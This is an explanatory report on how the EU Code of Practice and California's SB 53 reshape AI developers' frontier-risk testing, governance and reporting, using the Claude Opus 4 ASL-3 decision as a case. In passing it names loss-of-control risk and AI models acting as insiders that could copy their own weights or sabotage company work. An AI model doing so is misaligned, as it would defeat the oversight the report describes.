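# How regulation has reshaped AI developers' frontier-risk units since 2025

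## Frontier-risk units under voluntary commitments, 2023 to mid-2025

A frontier-risk unit is the staff inside an AI developer who test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and administer the company's rules for dealing with what they find. They test for a small number of risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on its own, or speeding up AI research beyond what people can supervise. The rules are in a document called the company's framework. It sets out the risks the company tests for, who makes decisions, and the capability thresholds, which are the levels of model ability at which the company must assess further or add safeguards.

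Companies organize and name this work differently. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team that runs tests and a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees its scaling policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. Google DeepMind relies on its safety researchers and several internal councils.

Until mid-2025, staff in frontier-risk units answered only to their employers. Since then, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 have attached legal consequences to their work, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Whether regulation has turned the units into compliance departments depends partly on what they were before.

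### One model, from first tests to system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a public *System Card* (2025) detailed enough for a reader to follow the decisions one by one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at issue, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A model that crossed the threshold needed a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2.

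Testing began during training. The Frontier Red Team examined several snapshots of the model, including "helpful-only" versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, since an attacker may find a way round refusals. Most of the tests could only rule the threshold out, by showing that the model lacked a skill. Showing that a model has reached a threshold usually takes a trial with human subjects, and Anthropic ran one. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Every participant made critical errors.

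The table sets the main biological results beside the lines that Anthropic used to read them. Both virology scores allow the model five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score as a multiple of the control group's | 2.8 or less: acceptable; 5 or more: significant extra risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, model working alone | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 83% | 55% |
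| Virology task 2, model working alone | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons questions on which the model did as well as experts or better | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

These results are mixed. On the planning trial, Claude Opus 4 stayed under the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, but the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 points, so the true figure could easily be over it. On one virology task, the model passed the threshold for ruling the capability in. On the knowledge questions, it scored slightly below the previous model, though Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade it by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers.

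The outcome depended on the burden of proof, because the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed. The Frontier Red Team wrote up its findings in a Capability Report, a separate group called Alignment Stress Testing wrote a critique of it, and both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. They concluded that they could not rule out the need for ASL-3 but could rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a provisional precaution, without claiming that it had reached the threshold, and released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

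The safeguards took longer to prepare than the verdict. Anthropic started on them before it had a model that needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes automatic filters that read what users send and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. When Anthropic re-ran its biology prompts with the filters on, the filters blocked every harmful response. The announcement also lists more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic make it hard to copy so large a file unnoticed. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the protections if later tests put the model below the threshold.

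The system card then reported all this publicly in more than 120 pages, leaving out some thresholds and results that Anthropic considered too sensitive. In September 2025 the company corrected figures in an unrelated coding evaluation. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks but shared only high-level findings with Anthropic. For chemical risks, Anthropic ran no evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes. But nobody outside the company had the authority to check the judgment as a whole. Anthropic's approach was also not typical. In a comparison of seven developers in July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a human trial of this kind.

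### From the first policies to the versions of mid-2025

The frameworks grew out of voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release. That September METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the responsible scaling policy, under which a developer would state in advance which safeguards a given capability requires and hold back if they were not ready. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company acknowledged an implicit duty to pause training if its scaling outran its safety procedures.

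OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which set up the Safety Advisory Group and assigned the Preparedness team to run safety drills. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, but neither took responsibility for enforcing it. The commitments made such frameworks an industry norm. Around the deadline, several companies that had no framework, including Meta,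 published one, and Google DeepMind issued a second version of its own.

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would suffice at "Critical", so the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

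The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for cyberattacks, which it kept on a list of capabilities to investigate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a full rewrite, still described as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

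Both companies partly covered internal use, meaning the use of their own models inside the company. OpenAI extended its tests to important agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) that only its staff would use, and called for safeguards against a misaligned model before any large-scale internal deployment of a system rated High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's deployment standards covered its employees as users, with access controls and monitoring instead of the heavier testing it required for public release.

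### Who could overrule the unit

The people who tested a model did not decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the decision and could do so without the group's participation, as the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appointed the group's chair and its members, who served one-year terms. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes the board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, as the body that oversees major model releases.

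Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Officer more weight. The officer and the chief executive decided together on each model, and before going ahead they had to share the decision and the underlying reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to fine-tune its corporate governance. The board did not vote on these decisions, but it had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. The policy did not specify what should happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. Google DeepMind left the approval of its response plans to internal councils. Frontier-risk units could therefore give warnings, but only company directors could stop a chief executive.

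Anthropic's staff could anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to board members if the complaint concerned the officer. OpenAI had a similar procedure. Anthropic also promised a yearly outside review, limited to whether it had followed its procedures.

### What a breach or a rewrite cost

No statute penalized companies for breaking their frameworks, so the record of breaches comes mostly from the companies themselves. The fullest account is a list from Anthropic's October 2024 review of its policy's first year, which is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability,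 such as step-by-step reasoning, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk from all of these lapses to be minimal.

In most cases, the remedy was to loosen the rule. The testing interval went from three months to six, and informal estimates replaced the fixed margin. Anthropic had fair reasons for this, having found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin with confidence. A company that admits missing a deadline by three days is also probably taking its deadlines seriously. But the same company wrote the rule, failed to meet it, assessed the harm and changed the rule, and outsiders had little to rely on except its word.

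Rewriting a framework could also change what a unit looked for. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's April rewrite no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the issue through its usage policies and misuse investigations. The rewrite also gave low priority to the safety drills of 2023, favouring continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards.

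Anthropic amended its policy twice that spring. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, saying that thresholds do not come in neat steps. On 14 May, days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to the systems that hold the weights. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the launch, pointed out that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier systems. Anthropic did log both changes publicly.

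Both frameworks also let the developer lower its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI could do so if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards, provided that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI announced the change and that it stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic included a similar option in a footnote, and added that it would then press the US government to regulate.

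### Two legal models in preparation

California came close to regulating frontier AI developers in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general could have sued developers for violations. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

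That same month Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that states use developers' expertise, since developers know most about their own models. Because it found systemic opacity across the industry, it also recommended making developers publish more about their safety practices and testing. To help outsiders check developers' claims, it proposed protection for whistleblowers, a legal safe harbour for independent evaluators and a system for reporting adverse events after release. It accepted thresholds based on computing power as imperfect but necessary, so long as the state could revise or replace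 them. Its eight principles include nothing equivalent to the liability and shutdown provisions of SB 1047. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which binds large developers to the frameworks they publish.

The European Union had already passed its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products, and a narrower class within it for models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then notify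 the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, though providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some duties. Providers must keep technical documentation, including their evaluation results, ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. They must also inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds the duties that fall on frontier-risk units. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

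The units already did much of what Article 55 requires. The duty to report incidents to an authority was new, and so was the breadth of the risks covered, which extends well beyond OpenAI's standard of thousands of deaths. But Article 55 does not set capability thresholds or specify who inside a company should decide or how much testing is enough.

Article 56 leaves such detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office encourages and helps to draw up. A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has formal technical standards. A provider that does not must show its compliance by other adequate means. The Act set 2 May 2025 as the date for a first code. Independent experts led the drafting, with several rounds of comment from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published the code on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect.

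## July 2025: the EU Code's risk-assessment cycle and required documents

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (the Code) turns the duties of Article 55 into a procedure. It applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, while the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter sets out which risks a frontier-risk unit must assess, in what order, and what the unit must document for the AI Office.

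### Drafting, signatures and refusals

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code's three chapters, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work on safety and security. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said the experts wrote four drafts over about ten months and held more than ten workshops with model providers. METR, the research institute RAND and all the Western developers of frontier models took part, he said.

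Signing the Code is voluntary because the AI Act accepts other proof of compliance, but the duties bind every provider. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing makes compliance easier to prove, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* (European Commission, 2025) that it will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code.

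Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to all three chapters, with a note that some signatures may take time to appear. The 21 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. A company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may also sign the safety chapter, but must then specify the models to which it will apply the measures.

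xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported AI safety, according to the statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must therefore prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta signed none of the chapters. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It still has to comply with the Act.

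A company that refuses to sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The Code thus remains the point of comparison for companies that reject it. The research organisation GovAI also concludes, in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, that the Commission draws on the Code when it assesses non-signatories' alternative measures.

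### From trigger points to a decision

The Code has ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them in full. The first six commitments cover the risk assessment.

A signatory starts by writing a framework or adapting its existing one. The framework describes when the company will test a model during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add at each capability level, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It also covers whether governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions, who inside the company is responsible for what (the subject of Commitment 8), and how the company will update the document. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice.

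While a model is in development, the unit runs light, often automated evaluations at trigger points the company has chosen and justified in advance. These can be dates, amounts of computing power, stages of training, or changes that widen who can use the model and with which tools. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the company test after every doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before new teams inside the company get access. Light evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards of rigour, but their results may call for closer investigation.

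The unit carries out a full assessment before the model goes on the market and repeats it if events undermine its conclusions. The unit identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether each is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and the unit starts the assessment again.

**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier;
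- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The unit must also look for other risks, starting from a long list of examples that includes major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. It keeps those that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market.

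The list closes two gaps from that spring, OpenAI's on manipulation and Anthropic's on cyberattacks, because both companies now need measurable levels for both risks. Campos called the earlier practice cherry-picking because each company chose its own set of risks, and none did better than the others on every count.

The unit then writes scenarios for each risk, which are concrete accounts of how the harm could happen. Campos considers this a major change. He said almost no company had publicly described the scenarios behind its thresholds, naming Meta as the exception, so outsiders had no basis for arguing that a threshold was too high or too low.

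To analyse the risks, the unit gathers background information from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases and expert interviews, and uses it to design evaluations. These must be valid and reproducible, and must include open-ended testing for unanticipated abilities. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks.

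Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier one, or the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must treat the lack of an outside test as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company uses the results for risk modelling, which traces how the model could lead to harm, and then estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but the Code also allows a grade such as "moderate". After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and gives outside evaluators free access to it for that purpose. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business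 days.

For each specified risk, the framework must define tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and they must include at least one that the current model has not reached. To reach a decision, the unit compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable, the tests missed something, or the safeguards fail. Claude Opus 4's narrow pass in Anthropic's planning trial shows why a margin matters. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so companies still face the problem that led Anthropic to drop its own fixed margin.

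Measure 4.2 then allows the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting it, or withdrawing it from the market, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development, release, and use, including the company's own use of the model. The full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, so the company relies mainly on the light tests for a model that only its staff use.

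Campos read this rule as ruling out the temporary safeguards that Anthropic's policy allowed when the full protections were not ready. That reading may be too strong, because a company could still go ahead with temporary safeguards if they made the risk acceptable by its own criteria. The company would have to defend that judgment to the AI Office, which it never had to do under a voluntary policy.

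**Adding safeguards.** Commitment 5 lists possible safety measures, such as filtering training data, blocking dangerous answers and releasing a model to vetted users first. The company picks the measures that suit its model, but they must withstand attempts to get round them. Commitment 6, which covers the theft of model weights, is more specific. The company's protections must at least aim to stop insiders, as well as a group of outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros and no initial access.

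Campos thought Anthropic had probably dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its own standard in May because they were harder to guard against than it expected, and because it would rather change the commitment than break it. The Code covers insiders and counts AI models among them, since a model could copy its own weights or sabotage the company's work. A company may replace most of the Code's listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective.

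The Code requires less for a model that a company classifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company can do this if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model scores at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially raise the risk. Such a model does not need outside evaluators. Campos gave the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model at once, shows that the largest is safe, and then has little left to do for the two smaller ones. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the cycle, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4, for example, could qualify.

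### Cyber offence, from tier to monitoring

METR's template gives a worked example of what a company might write about cyber offence. The table follows that risk through the cycle. The examples in the middle column come mostly from METR, and the right-hand column is based on the Code.

| Step | What it could mean for cyber offence | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Set a tier in advance | A model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Framework |
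| Forecast the next tier | Early, middle and late estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Framework |
| Run light tests | Automated hacking benchmarks at each doubling of effective computing power | Internal records, available to the AI Office on request |
| Write and model scenarios | A self-spreading worm built on several elite exploits; simultaneous attacks on electricity substations | Model Report: results of the risk modelling |
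| Evaluate fully | Hacking tests by the unit and outside evaluators on a version with minimal safeguards | Model Report: methods, results, random samples, outside reports |
| Estimate the risk | Probability of such an attack and its cost, with and without safeguards | Model Report |
| Decide | Comparison with the tier, allowing for a safety margin | Model Report: justification and the conditions under which it fails |
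| Add safeguards | Identity checks for users who want advanced hacking help, monitoring, output filters | Framework for the plan; Model Report for what the company did and its limits |
| Monitor after release | Watching for the model's use in known malware | Updated Model Report, or an incident report under Commitment 9 |

METR is concerned about a model that can carry out damaging attacks at no greater cost than human experts. It uses the eight-hour threshold as a proxy because a unit can measure it. The safety margin is important because a developer whose model reliably solves six-hour challenges in testing has to ask whether better tools, or another month of training, would take it past eight. If so, the safeguards for that tier should already be ready. METR calls for strong protection of the weights before a company develops such a model, and identity checks and filters before it releases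 one.

METR warned that the Code does not prescribe the example's tier or safeguards, that the safeguards may not be sufficient, and that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm. A developer whose model has already passed the tier would need to write a higher one, since the Code always requires a tier that the model has not reached.

In November METR issued a revised version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025), with a key marking which passages derive from the Code, from California's SB 53, or from neither. METR said it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so by METR's assessment a company that only filled in the template would not meet that requirement.

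### What the Model Report must contain

Companies send the AI Office a Model Report for each model, although one report can cover several models when the assessment of one makes no sense without the other. The central part, required by Measure 7.2, is the company's justification for going ahead. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins used, how the company reached its decision, and whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced it. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

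The company must update the report if one of these conditions comes about. For example, a developer might base its judgment of cyber-offence risk on the assumption that users cannot remove the model's refusals. If someone then published a reliable way to remove them, the developer would have to assess the risk again.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to document the evidence behind its decision. It must set out how it identified the risks, its risk estimates, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and all relevant evaluation results, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance. The company must also compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability. Finally, it must describe the safeguards and their limitations, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including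 any use of other AI models in that work.

For every relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs. If the AI Office asks, the company must supply enough further samples to judge the result. A model can score low because it lacks a skill, because it refused to try, or because the test software had a bug. Reviewers can often tell which by reading the transcripts, but not from the score alone. Five samples are few for a test with hundreds of runs, so the usefulness of this requirement depends heavily on how often the AI Office asks for more.

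The remaining parts are more descriptive. Under Measure 7.1 the company explains how it built the model, how the model differs from its others, how people use it (including to develop or oversee other models), and which versions are available. It also supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and the principles the model should follow. Measure 7.4 covers reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers. If no outsider tested the model, the company must show that one of the exceptions applied. Under Measure 7.5 the company reports developments that could affect risk beyond the one model, such as a new way to improve capabilities or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read.

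Nearly all of this goes to the AI Office and not to the public. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary can leave out commercially sensitive details. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this limit on publication for sharply reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. A regulator may therefore learn much more about a model with little or no new information reaching the public.

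### How this compares with a system card

Campos described Model Reports as "basically system cards" for the AI Office, which is a fair description of the testing results. A unit that could produce a card like the one for Claude Opus 4 already had much of the evidence for a Model Report, but most companies had less. CSET found the Code's measures significantly more rigorous than existing practice and cited research in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

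The Code changes what evidence companies must share and when. Anthropic kept some sensitive thresholds and results out of its public card, but under the Code it cannot use sensitivity as a reason to withhold relevant ones from the AI Office. Before the Code, companies could also choose when to publish a card. Campos pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and that OpenAI's research tool based on its o3 model was available before the o3 card. The Code requires a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though companies that first submit an interim version get a short extension.

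Four tasks go beyond what a system card normally contains:

1. **Forecasts.** A system card describes a model as it stands. In its framework, a signatory must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. A forecast lets a company start on safeguards early, as Anthropic had done with ASL-3.

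2. **Risk estimates.** Most frontier-risk units measured what a model could do and compared the result with a threshold. The Code also requires them to estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Campos's example was a statement that, with given safeguards, the chance of someone misusing a model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1% and 10%. He suspected that some companies already made such estimates privately but kept them back for fear of bad publicity. His hope was that governments, at least, would now see them. But a company may answer with a single word, and a grade of "moderate" tells the AI Office far less than a range would.

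3. **Framework assessments.** Every twelve months, counted from a model's release, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds for doubt, a signatory must review its own framework. It asks whether the framework suits its models now and over the coming year. It also lists each instance in which it failed to follow the framework, with the reasons, and a plan to fix any problem likely to recur. Anthropic's review of October 2024 did something similar voluntarily. Under the Code the company still writes the review itself. It does not have to send the review to the AI Office automatically, though any update to the framework goes there with an explanation of what changed and why.

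4. **Records for the regulator.** Under Measure 10.1 a signatory keeps detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, the products it is part of, its evaluations and its safeguards, and retains them for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of its key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, and be able to justify its choice of methods. It need not store the second group in one place, and can assemble it when the AI Office asks. A decision that a few people made in a meeting now needs a trace that an official could read years later.

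The four tasks involve a good deal of writing for a regulator, which supports the view that the Code pushes frontier-risk units towards compliance work. Lawyers can do some of this work, such as keeping a changelog, but other parts, such as estimating when a model will be able to run a cyberattack on its own, require people who understand the models. The Code also adds to the testing through its compulsory list of risks, outside evaluators and minimum standards for test teams. Whether compliance or technical work grows more depends on how companies staff the tasks and how closely the AI Office reads what it receives.

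### Five to fifteen companies, setting their own limits

The experts who led the drafting wrote the Code assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. The threshold covered only a handful of models when the EU passed the Act, and estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years.

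The Code's demands suit a company with a large safety staff. Outside evaluators, weeks of testing per risk and security against professional thieves would be a heavy burden for a small developer whose model is far from the frontier. The drafters asked the Commission to narrow the scope by updating the threshold, letting providers contest the presumption quickly, or adding criteria based on capabilities. According to Campos, they had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, which California later used in SB 53. The Code eases the burden somewhat by letting small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

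The main objection to the Code is that frontier companies define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could find the same ability in their models, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking the Code.

The Code leaves companies some choice of method because, according to its recitals (the numbered principles that open the text), nobody yet knows the most effective ways to make these models safe. Under the recitals, the Code should therefore encourage companies to improve on current methods and recognise alternatives that work as well or better. Scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk. Campos defended setting goals and allowing different ways of reaching them, rather than prescribing a process. In his view this approach is harder to game, because each measure serves a broader commitment and a company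 can satisfy the letter of the measure but still fail the commitment.

These reasons are convincing for tests and safeguards, which change quickly and which companies understand best. They are weaker for the limits because, unlike measuring a model's hacking skill, deciding how much risk of a major attack the public should bear is not a technical question, and the developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

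CSET acknowledged that companies choose their own limits, but argued that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release because they must fix those limits in advance. Anthropic, however, had fixed its security standard in advance and still changed it days before a release. The Code lets signatories update their frameworks, and does not clearly forbid a change shortly before a launch. But the company must explain the change to the AI Office, which has the power to act if the explanation is unconvincing, and must still be able to show that the new limits make the overall risk acceptable.

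Discretion also makes it hard for the AI Office to compare companies' results, a problem GovAI identified in biological risk assessment. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so even an official who reads every Model Report may struggle to tell which of two models is more dangerous.

The AI Office has since begun to narrow the companies' discretion through its interpretation of the Code. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce that discusses how to apply the Code. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the office addressed marginal-risk clauses, which let a company accept a danger because its model adds little to the risk that other models already pose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks contained similar provisions on competitors. The office told signatories that such clauses may apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and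 procedure, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) in the German trade outlet Digital Magazin. The companies still write their own risk tiers, but they can no longer count on routinely relaxing them because a competitor has taken greater risks.

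## How the EU Code divides responsibility inside a company

Companies set their own limits under the Code, so it matters who inside the company applies them. In mid-2025 the testers at OpenAI and Anthropic advised on releases but did not decide them. Commitment 8 of the Code has three measures, which cover who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, what resources those people get, and whether staff can speak up.

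### Four responsibilities and a presumption

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the tests, the safeguards and the response to a serious incident. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and monitoring how they manage the risks. Assurance means advising the board on whether the process is adequate, after internal and sometimes outside checks.

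The company divides these responsibilities among its directors (or another independent body, such as a council), its senior executives, its operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The division has to suit the company's structure and complexity, which gives companies a lot of discretion. The measure also describes one arrangement that is presumed to comply if the company adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models.

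| Responsibility | Who holds it in the presumed structure | Version for small and medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more independent bodies | Mainly one director |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, and the managers under them | No separate version |
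| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research, product development or any other business that may create the risk | At least one senior executive with this task |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee, with an internal audit function behind them and outside auditors as appropriate | Directors periodically assess the process, for example by approving the yearly framework assessment |

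The presumption works like a safe harbour, so a company that follows it does not have to argue that its division of responsibility is good enough. A company that chooses a different structure must be ready to defend it to the AI Office. Measure 8.1 does not require a company to create a frontier-risk unit, appoint a chief risk officer or put its testers in a particular department. However, the company's framework must describe how it has allocated the responsibilities, and each Model Report must explain how it reached the decision to go ahead.

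Suppose a new model comes close to a company's threshold for cyber offence. In the presumed structure, the head of research owns the risk, so managers under that executive have to arrange the safeguards or slow the project. Staff working for the risk executive assess the model and object if they think the safeguards are too weak. Internal auditors check whether everyone followed the framework and report to the board committee, which can question all of them.

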